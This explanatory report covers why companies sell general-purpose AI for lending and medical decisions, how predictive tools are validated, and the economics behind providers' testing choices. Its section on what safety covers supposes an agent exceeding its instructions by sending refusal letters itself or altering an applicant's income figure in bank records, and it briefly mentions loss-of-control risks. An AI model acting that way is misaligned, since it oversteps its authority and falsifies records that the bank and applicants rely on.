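# Commercial Incentives to Sell General-Purpose AI for Decisions, and Their Effect on Safety

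## What general-purpose AI decision systems and predictive analytics are

General-purpose AI is a model, or a product built on one, that can do many kinds of task without separate training for each. The same model can summarise a medical record, answer an angry customer and recommend whether a bank should grant a loan. AI companies sell these models, and agents built on them, for decisions in lending, medicine, hiring, insurance and many other areas. They compete with predictive analytics products and are sometimes layered on top of them. Predictive analytics products are an older kind of software that estimates one defined outcome, such as loan default, from structured data on past cases. Either kind can serve as a decision system, which is software that selects, recommends or carries out an action in a particular case.

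Predictive products predate general-purpose AI systems by several decades. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) traces credit scoring to the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks and card issuers used it. Courts, hospitals and schools have since adopted similar tools. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in places where judges see a computed risk score before deciding whether to grant a defendant pretrial release. All of these tools are "narrow AI", which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that do only one task or a few very similar ones.

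### One loan application, two kinds of software

Suppose a plumber asks a bank for $10,000 to replace a van. If the bank uses a credit model, a developer built it long before the plumber applied, using records of past accounts that show what the lender knew at the start and whether the borrower later defaulted. Most borrowers repay, so the hard part is finding enough defaults; the Federal Reserve gives a traditional rule of thumb of at least 1,500. The developer then uses a regression to choose the facts that best predict default, typically eight to fifteen of them, such as past late payments or the share of a credit limit already in use, and to assign points to each. The points add up to a score, which corresponds to odds of repayment. Odds of nine to one mean a 10% chance of default.

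When the plumber applies, the software fills in the same fields, adds the points and returns a figure, say 8%. The lender's rule turns that figure into a decision by approving applications below a cut-off and refusing those above it. Each lender sets the cut-off to suit its business. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically". For example, a letter explaining that the old van was stolen has no effect, because the software has no field for it.

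A general-purpose model can read the whole file, including the letter. The bank steers it with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before users talk to it. These instructions can be very brief. In *Janus* (2026), a paper on verifiable records for AI agents, one model reads a consumer loan application and extracts the name, account, amount, currency and purpose. A second model, acting as underwriter, receives those items with the original text and, in one version of the test, a lending limit of 5,000 euros. It must return a yes or no and a one-sentence reason. Neither prompt requires an estimate of the probability of default or gives the cost of a default. In the lending prompt from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, the model also chooses the applicant's interest-rate tier. A bank's own prompts would presumably be longer than these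 research prompts, but adding rules does not prevent every error. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes a design in which a single model decides directly from the application and a guidebook. This design is fast, but it can miss a rule violation that becomes apparent only after several steps of reasoning.

The software is an agent when it uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. After recommending a refusal, an agent might write to the plumber, ask for last year's tax return and update the bank's records. The bank chooses whether to require human review, which means that a person checks an output before it takes effect.

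Many products combine the two kinds. A vendor can put a chat window in front of an ordinary credit model, or an agent can call such a model as a tool. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tests customer-service agents, including a language model that handles a loan application by using separate tools to verify identity, fetch a credit report and analyse the credit score. Loan officers had long used computed scores in a similar way, as one item among several. When an agent calls a well-tested credit model, that testing covers the score the model returns but not what the agent does with it.

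### Prediction, valuation and action

An 8% chance of default is a prediction, and a bank cannot act on it without knowing what a default would cost. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines judgment as working out what each possible result of an action is worth. In its example, a bank deciding whether to approve a suspicious card payment needs the chance of fraud and some idea of how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent payment or turn away an honest customer.

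For the plumber's loan, say that the bank earns $1,000 if the plumber repays and loses $9,000 if not. With a default probability of *p*, the expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × $1,000 − *p* × $9,000 = $1,000 − *p* × $10,000.

The expected gain is positive only when *p* is below 1,000/(1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. At the model's estimate of 8%, the bank expects to gain $200, so it lends. If the true risk is 15%, the same loan has an expected loss of $500. The bank acted reasonably on the estimate, but the seven-point error led it to make a loan it should have declined.

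A different valuation can also change the decision. A second bank that recovers more from defaulters, and so loses only $4,000 on each, should lend up to a default risk of 20%. It should approve an applicant with a 15% risk, whom the first bank should refuse.

Doctors have used the same arithmetic since 1980. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) restates the Pauker–Kassirer rule, under which treatment makes sense once the probability of disease exceeds harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is the harm of treating a healthy patient and benefit is the benefit of treating a sick one. The rule gives the bank's 10% if "treat" is replaced with "refuse the loan". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 10% threshold for advanced surgery on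 ovarian tumours, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range anywhere from 5% to 40%. More data on tumours would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give each kind of error.

The loan calculation also counts only the bank's money. An honest plumber who cannot replace the van loses work, but the formula leaves out that loss. The plumber's loss is an externality of the software sale, meaning a cost that falls on someone other than the bank and its supplier.

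An institution's actions can change the outcome that the model predicted. A smaller loan or a longer repayment period might lower the plumber's risk, but a model of default under past terms doesn't directly predict that effect. Liu and colleagues formally distinguish picking people by their risk if nobody intervenes, written E[*Y*(0) | *X*], from picking them by how much the intervention would change the result, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y* is the outcome and *X* is what the institution knows about the person. The people most at risk are not always the people an intervention would help most, so acting on an accurate prediction can fail to improve outcomes.

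### Calibration, ranking and validation

Since the bank compares the model's figure with 10%, the figure itself has to be right. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the applicants given a 10% chance of default should default. AUC, a different and more widely quoted measure, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here a defaulter) above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

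AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so a bank can lose money using a model with a high AUC. A model that halves every applicant's true risk still ranks everyone correctly, but it returns 9% for an applicant whose real risk is 18%, and the bank makes a loan with an expected loss of $800. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

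Validation means testing whether a system works for a stated use, on cases like those it will handle. Internal validation draws those cases from the population that supplied the training data. External validation draws them from another place, period or setting, and is usually the harder test. Banks and hospitals have long experience with both. A general-purpose model is harder to validate because it has no single use and may never output a probability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

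### The trade-off inside a language model's answer

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could exercise judgment, which fairly described the software of the time. That assumption no longer holds when a model outputs "approve" for a loan application. The output reflects some weighting of the two possible errors, approving a bad loan and rejecting a good one, even if nobody at the provider or the bank chose that weighting.

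*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure that weighing. The team gave language models written medical cases and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. Comparing the answers across many cases shows how many unnecessary referrals a model's recommendations in effect equate with one missed emergency. The work started from ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that Ramaswamy and colleagues had found to catch only 48% of emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of other patients. Poor medical knowledge does not seem to explain those errors, because the models that Yamin's team tested, including the one reportedly behind the service, distinguished sicker patients from less sick ones with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99.

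Telling that underlying model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. A simple change of threshold should have added some needless referrals, so the default answers must have been worse than the model's own probabilities allowed. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have followed a single consistent trade-off between the two errors. They could not rerun the service itself, whose system prompt and configuration are not public.

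Telling a model how much worse one error is than another therefore helps, but a deployer cannot assume that the model will apply that ratio. Larger models mostly followed it. Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, and some small models working without step-by-step reasoning barely adjusted theirs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of four diagnosis tasks, found that every model tested had trouble both describing the trade-off in its own decisions and adopting one on request. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares three phrasings of the same decision with identical payoffs, and finds that models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was phrased as a bet. A credit model with a written cut-off avoids these problems because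 its threshold is a number in a rule, which an auditor can read.

### Providers, deployers and intended use

The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model and sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations, such as the bank in the plumber's loan example. Either can add safeguards, which are technical or contractual measures that limit harmful behaviour or use. For example, a provider might forbid fully automatic loan refusals in its terms, and a bank might block the agent from sending letters.

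*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A software firm that builds a lending product on someone else's model is therefore a provider under the Act, even though it would be called a deployer in the everyday sense.

Intended use is the purpose for which a seller offers a product, and it often determines which rules apply. The Act's equivalent term, "intended purpose", covers uses described in technical documents and instructions, and also in promotional or sales materials and statements, so sales claims can become part of the product's legal description. A credit model's purpose is clear from its design, but a general-purpose model can be tried on almost any task, so its purpose depends heavily on what the seller claims.

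### What safety covers

People use "AI safety" to refer to at least three different concerns, and selling general-purpose AI for decisions raises all of them. The most ordinary is a wrong or harmful decision about a person. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to a plumber who would have repaid it, lend to one whom the debt will ruin, or treat two equally qualified applicants differently because of their names.

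Agents can also act beyond their instructions. A bank might ask an agent only for a recommendation, but the agent might send the refusal letter itself or alter an income figure in the records to make the file look consistent. Either action would be a failure even if the prediction were perfectly calibrated.

The largest worry is harm far outside the bank. Criminals can use the same general-purpose model to write malicious software, and some researchers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, contrasted the "concrete, common" risks of predictive systems with risks from the most advanced models, which it called speculative and remote for the moment, though possibly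 catastrophic. That description was soon out of date for misuse, because by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues also judged that the systems of that date still lacked the capabilities for a loss of control.

Evidence about one of these worries may not apply to the others. A study showing that a model estimates defaults accurately doesn't show a bank whether an agent will leave its records alone. Similarly, proof that a model refuses to help with weapons is no reason to trust its view of a plumber's finances. Even the main international assessment doesn't cover all of these worries. The 2026 edition, from Bengio and colleagues, narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, which the previous edition had included. The financial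 incentive to test for each worry also differs. A bank that loses $9,000 on every default has its own reason to check the default estimates, but much less reason to pay to test whether the same model would help a stranger break into a hospital's computers.

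## How predictive analytics products are validated, and where they have failed

Banks check their default estimates using a routine that lenders and hospitals have developed over decades. It starts well before anyone fits a model and continues for as long as the model is in use. Errors can enter at every stage, and some of the worst have little to do with statistics.

### The life of a predictive product

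The developer of the credit model that scored the plumber first had to choose an outcome to predict. The developer chose default, and had to define it as something that account records show, such as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years of borrowing. The bank wants to know whether the loan will make money, and the recorded event is a stand-in for that. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call what the buyer cares about the "construct" and the recorded stand-in the "target".

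An otherwise accurate model can fail if it predicts a poor proxy for what its users need to know. ImpactPro, a product from the health company Optum, helps decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk. It predicts healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs. Patients with poor access to care have lower costs than their illnesses would suggest, so the software can rate a sick person as low-risk even when it predicts their costs correctly.

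The developer then assembles past cases, which are rarely a fair sample of future ones. A lender's records, for example, don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Past treatment also distorts the data. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital readmission model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care more often, and the better care had lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who could do without such care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

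Fitting the model comes next and is often the easiest part. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, found that more complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than regressions. It kept the regressions because people could interpret them.

The developer tests the fitted model on cases held back from the fitting, which shows whether the model has picked up a general pattern or only memorised its examples. A second, external test uses later cases. For instance, a model fitted to loans made in 2019 might be tested on loans made in 2022, after the economy and the mix of applicants have changed.

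The institution also has to set a threshold, like the bank's 10%. A threshold that works in one place can fail in another, even if the model still ranks people well. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts use before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Suppose a certain score meant a 20% risk in the original data. The same score means a risk of about 2% where the odds of reoffending are ten times lower, so a judge who keeps the original threshold will detain people who pose little danger. Wang and colleagues report that this mismatch led to over-detention.

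Once the product is in use, the institution monitors it for drift, a growing mismatch between the cases the model was trained on and the cases it now handles. Staff compare predictions with what happened, and refit or retire the model when the two diverge. For loans this can take years, since a borrower may default long after the decision. The institution's own decisions can also cause drift. If a hiring model assesses a group badly and people from that group stop applying to employers that use it, the developer gets even fewer examples of them to train on.

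A provider of general-purpose AI carries out some version of most of these steps. It collects data, trains a model, tests it on questions held back from training and watches how customers use it. But it skips the first step, which is to choose an outcome in the customer's files, such as default within two years, that the model must predict. Without that choice, the provider has nothing to compare forecasts with, so it cannot check calibration for loans, set a sensible threshold or notice drift. A bank can choose the outcome when it puts the model to work, and can then carry out most of the remaining steps. It has to do this separately for each use, though, with a model whose training data it usually cannot inspect and which the provider may replace within months.

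### What American bank supervisors ask for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing that the guidance had been replaced.

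The agencies divided validation into three parts. Reviewers first examine a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design suits its purpose. For a credit model, they might ask why the developer chose these variables, or whether the past borrowers resemble the bank's present applicants. In ongoing monitoring, staff check that the model still works as intended as customers, products and data sources change. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's forecasts with what happened. If the bank lends to 1,000 people with a predicted default risk of 8%, about 80 should default. If 150 default, and the loans have the same terms as the plumber's, the bank loses $500,000 on a group from which it expected to earn $200,000.

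The 2011 guidance also called for "effective challenge", which means criticism of a model by people able to get it changed. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, quotes the agencies' view that such challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". This part of the guidance dealt most directly with commercial pressure, such as the pressure on a reviewer to pass a loan-approval model when their bonus rises with the number of loans.

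On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but covers them much more briefly. It also keeps effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing; the word "incentives" no longer appears in the definition. KPMG points out that models bought from vendors are still subject to the same principles as models a bank builds itself. A bank therefore still has reason to look beyond a seller's accuracy figures.

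The largest changes concern how much a bank must do. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the old guidance gave no method for sorting models by risk, while the new guidance endorses matching effort to a model's complexity, importance and extent of use. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC wrote in its bulletin that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to KPMG, supervisors can still act when poor risk management is tied to unsafe practices or a violation of law. Since loans take years to go bad, it is too early to know whether banks will validate less and be harmed as a result.

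The guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers only part of a product that combines a credit model with an agent. SR 26-2 applies to the credit model that returns the plumber's 8%, but not to the agent that reads the 8% and decides what to do next.

Banks are still responsible for managing the excluded systems. In a footnote to *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls on anything the guidance leaves out. Credit and privacy laws also still apply. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a compliance blog post from December 2026, gives the example of an AI assistant that helps analysts sort credit applications. If the bank then turns someone down, it must still give that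 person the specific, actual reasons for the refusal.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC repeated the promise in its spring risk report, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. As of 2 December, the OCC's list of the year's notices, *2026 Bulletins*, included no such request.

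By June, regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for those conversations, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the federal government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it starts with a system's purpose. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may write down before it deploys a system, including its intended and excluded uses, which data it can reach and when a person should review its actions. Examiners are to consider the possible consequences of a failure more than the system's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be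 riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

However, the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Supervisors have fifteen years of guidance on validating credit models, whose outcomes anyone can count, but only a list of things a bank may consider for systems with no fixed outcome.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A product with a narrow purpose is easier to test, but it can still work badly. In 2017 Epic, one of the largest American health technology companies, released a tool that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had one use and predicted one outcome, and hospitals keep plentiful records of both. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool.

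*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range that Epic had claimed. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of about 33%) and frequently raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the score that triggers an alert, but because the model ranks patients so poorly, this would also cause many more false alarms.

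Epic disputed the study, partly over the definition of sepsis, which Epic had based on billing codes. The study's senior author says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, so a test based on such codes can credit the software with an alert that came after doctors had already recognised the illness. Both AUCs can be correct for the outcomes they measure, but a hospital buying software for early warning needs the stricter measure.

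The tool's accuracy also varies between hospitals, so Michigan's figure may not apply elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison across hospitals by researchers from three universities. The tool tended to do worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

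Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after the 2021 study and a series of news reports. That version had obvious commercial appeal, because the seller didn't have to fit a model to each hospital and the hospital didn't have to wait for one. This does not prove that sales pressure inflated the claimed AUC, since the choice of definition may explain much of the gap. But hospitals had little incentive to check the claim, because a hospital that ran a careful test would bear the whole cost while every other customer could read the result for free. The Michigan study came four years after the tool's release.

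### Seven objections to predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues cite Epic's tool as one of several failures in a much broader argument about "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples and studied eight closely. They chose products that were widespread, used for serious decisions, still in use and well enough documented to examine.

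| Product | What the buyer wants to know | What the software predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whether to interview or hire |
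| Navigate | Risk of dropping out | Varies by school, for example graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to offer a high-risk programme |
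| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

Sellers of these products commonly promise accuracy, fairness and savings on staff time. HireVue advertised "Fast. Fair. Flexible." on its front page. Upstart described its model as significantly more accurate than traditional lending models, but acknowledged elsewhere that it could not guarantee the model's accuracy in a bad economy. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to these promises.

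One problem is a mismatch between what a product is meant to measure and what it actually predicts, as with ImpactPro's use of costs. Another is a mismatch between the training data and the place where the product is used, as with the Public Safety Assessment. A third, which Liu and colleagues expressed formally, is that predicting a person's risk doesn't show what an intervention would do about it. An intervention can even cause the predicted harm. For example, setting higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.

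Accuracy is also limited when the outcome depends on someone's future life. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice and a simple model that used two facts both did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 facts about each defendant.

Simple arithmetic illustrates the objection about fairness between groups. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model gives every defendant a reoffending risk of either 50% or 10%, and a court detains everyone at 50%. The model gives the higher figure to 500 people in one group of 1,000, but to only 250 in another group of the same size. The first group contains 700 people who would not reoffend, and the court detains 250 of them, or 36%. The second contains 800 such people, and the court detains 125, or 16%. The model is calibrated for both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be detained if they are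 in the first. Wang and colleagues point to theorems showing that a calibrated model cannot in general equalise these error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Better engineering will not remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

People also need a way to contest a decision, and a proper appeal takes up some of the staff time the software was meant to save. Dutch authorities, using an algorithm they introduced in 2013, wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. The prime minister and cabinet eventually resigned.

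The last objection is that people change their behaviour when they are scored. One proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher, which would have given people a reason not to look after their kidneys. Few patients would probably have acted on that, but job applicants and borrowers can much more easily change the information a model uses to score them.

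Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight products, and the evidence was often partial because developers had disclosed so little. Wang and colleagues conclude that such software should be considered illegitimate by default, and that its developers should have to show why it is not harmful. Because they chose the products for their importance, the results show that the flaws are common among consequential products, but not how often predictive software in general causes harm.

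Kleinberg and colleagues defend statistical prediction by arguing that many decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know only how likely rain is, because carrying one has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues cite this argument but reply that few decisions about people work this way. They found none in which the best intervention was clear without a causal model.

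Johnson and Zhang compare prediction with the eligibility rules of government programmes. Officials typically choose attributes that seem relevant, divide them into crude categories such as "in poverty", and never test whether the rule serves its purpose. Interest groups can get their favoured categories added. With a predictive model, officials must at least name a measurable goal. Wang and colleagues call this analysis insightful, but answer that officials could test their rules too, and that simple formulas a clerk can work out by hand are often as accurate as machine learning.

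Human judgment is costly, biased and inconsistent, and several of the seven objections apply to it too. A loan officer also learns only from the borrowers who got loans. A judge who estimated everyone's risk correctly would face the same conflict between kinds of fairness. Whether a product does harm therefore depends on what it replaces, so a list of its flaws cannot settle the question, though a controlled trial sometimes could. The argument about the burden of proof still holds, because the developer and the buyer are in the best position to run such a trial.

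A language model that recommends refusing a loan falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition, because nobody trained it to predict a defined outcome. Most of the objections still apply to it. For example, the applicant needs a way to appeal, and refusing the loan may be the wrong response to a real risk. Critics of ImpactPro could point to costs as the wrong target, but critics of the language model would first have to work out what, if anything, it was estimating.

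### What general-purpose AI can borrow

Researchers in Michigan could show that Epic's tool fell short because Epic had sold it for one purpose, that purpose implied which outcome to measure, and the hospital could check the tool's results against its own records. A bank can create the same conditions for a general-purpose model, even if it also uses the model for other work.

The bank would first write down a use, for example recommending approval or refusal of vehicle loans up to $25,000, and the uses it rules out. Then it would choose an outcome, such as falling 90 days behind within two years, and require the model to output a probability of that outcome with its recommendation. Choosing an outcome takes more thought for some uses. For a customer-service agent, it might be whether an independent reviewer finds that each refund followed company policy.

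The local test could use 1,000 of the bank's own past loans. If the model's estimates average 8% and are accurate, the bank should find about 80 defaults, though chance would usually put the count between 63 and 97. The test would clearly detect a true risk of 15% but could easily miss one of 9%, so a bank with thin margins needs a larger sample. Even a larger sample would leave out applicants the bank had refused.

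Testing a language model on old loans poses a further problem, because the model may have learned from text written after the bank made the loans. That text could mention a later recession or the bankruptcy of a borrower's employer. A safer test is to have the model score new applications, without acting on the scores, and wait for the outcomes. But providers replace their models every few months, so the version tested may be gone before the two-year wait ends. The bank could instead use an earlier outcome, such as a missed payment in the first three months, which would give a faster but rougher check.

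## Why companies sell one AI system for many kinds of decision

When a bank validates a general-purpose model for vehicle loans, the provider could have done some of the work once for every bank. Most providers have little financial reason to do that work because of how they spend and earn money.

### A large cost paid once

A provider of general-purpose AI spends heavily on researchers, chips, data and training before the model brings in any revenue. It can then sell the finished model for decisions about loans, contracts and insurance claims with little further development. A predictive analytics company cannot reuse its models this way, because a model of loan default is useless for predicting hospital readmissions. For each new product, it has to choose an outcome to predict, collect past cases and fit a new model to them.

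Adding a new kind of decision to the ones it already sells costs a provider very little, but each decision still costs something to produce. A language model uses a noticeable amount of computing for every answer, while a credit model adds up a dozen numbers at almost no expense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's finances (Parekh, 2026). These figures overstate the cost of answering customers because they include spending on other uses.

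Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and the rest from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Customers pay by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Sonnet 5.5, one of the cheaper Claude models, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If the plumber's loan file runs to 20,000 tokens and the model writes 500 in reply, the bank pays about 4.5 cents for the decision. An agent that went through the whole file thirty times while checking documents would cost about $1.35 at the same rates. Revenue therefore grows as customers delegate more work, even if they hire nobody new.

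The provider earns 4.5 cents whether the plumber repays or defaults, but the bank loses $9,000 on a default. The provider can eventually lose a customer by making bad recommendations, but a bank may need years to notice that its loan recommendations were bad.

Subscriptions instead charge by the seat, meaning per employee with access. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations charges $20 per seat per month plus the usual token fees. A bank that first buys seats for its programmers can later give its loan officers access to the same product, and pays more as they use it.

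This kind of expansion shows up in net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, meaning those customers were paying roughly nine times as much. The figure doesn't separate new kinds of work from more of the same work, and Parekh attributes the company's growth mainly to Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Decisions about borrowers or patients account for more of the expected growth than of the revenue so far.

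### What the buyer saves

A bank that already uses a model for customer emails can try it on loan applications without negotiating with a new supplier. The bank has a contract, its security staff have reviewed the product, and its engineers have connected it to the bank's records. Many companies don't need a new contract even for their first use, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through cloud accounts that their customers already hold.

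The buyer of a general-purpose model also needs little labelled data, meaning past cases with known outcomes, so the model will give answers from the first day. A small lender that makes 200 vehicle loans a year, of which ten default, would need 150 years to collect the 1,500 defaults that a traditional credit model requires. It could buy a generic credit score instead, but there may be no such product for a less common decision, such as whether to extend a struggling borrower's loan.

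The same shortage of cases makes that answer hard to check. With ten defaults a year, the lender cannot tell an accurate model from one whose risk estimates are off by several percentage points. So the buyers who gain most from a product that needs no data are often the least able to validate it.

### What validation does to the arithmetic

If a hypothetical provider spends $1 billion developing a model and sells it for 1,000 distinct uses, development costs $1 million per use. Validating each use for another $2 million would triple the cost per use to $3 million, and total validation would cost twice as much as development.

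In general, with development cost *F*, validation cost *v* and *n* uses, the cost per use is

*F*/*n* + *v*.

Adding uses shrinks the first term but not the second, because a test on vehicle loans shows very little about travel insurance claims. The more general the product, the more validation dominates its cost:

| Number of uses | Development per use | Validation per use | Validation's share of the total |
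|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| 100 | $10 million | $2 million | 17% |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $2 million | 67% |
| 10,000 | $0.1 million | $2 million | 95% |

Suppose a specialised rival spends $4 million building a model for one of these uses and $2 million validating it. At 1,000 uses, the general-purpose provider can match that validation and still have half the rival's costs. If it skips validation, its costs fall to a sixth of the rival's, so a provider competing on price will be tempted to skip it.

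There are also good reasons for the deployer to do some of the testing. The bank holds the loan records, knows its applicants and chooses the cut-off. A tool can perform well at one institution and badly at another, as the Epic Sepsis Model did, so a provider's test would not show how well the tool works at every bank. But the provider and the bank may each rely on the other to do the testing, so that it never happens.

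A provider would still pay for validation if the results brought in more profit than they cost. Suppose the invented provider earns $30 million a year from mortgage lenders, and published evidence of accuracy would raise that by 10%. The extra $3 million would cover a $2 million test. But if the provider replaced its model every six months and had to repeat the whole test each time, testing would cost $4 million a year, more than it brought in. For a use that earns only $1 million a year, a 10% increase would bring in $100,000, too little to cover even one test. Providers that reason this way would test their systems for their largest markets and neglect small ones, even where a wrong answer would harm the person concerned just as much.

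Banks could also share the cost of testing. Fifty banks that each spent $200,000 on similar tests would spend $10 million in total, whereas the provider could do the common part for $2 million and charge each bank $50,000. Regulators, buyers or courts can also give providers more financial reason to test, by refusing untested products or making providers pay for accidents.

### Anthropic's accounts

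How much these incentives matter depends partly on how badly a provider needs new revenue. The best evidence on that is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its initial public offering, and an amendment a week later that added third-quarter results.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly revenue grew 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, mainly because of $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced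 revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Most revenue comes from a fairly small group of customers. The more than 11,900 that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74% of it, and about 250 of them had each spent over $10 million. The five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a single large customer has real power to bargain for lower prices, better evidence or fewer restrictions.

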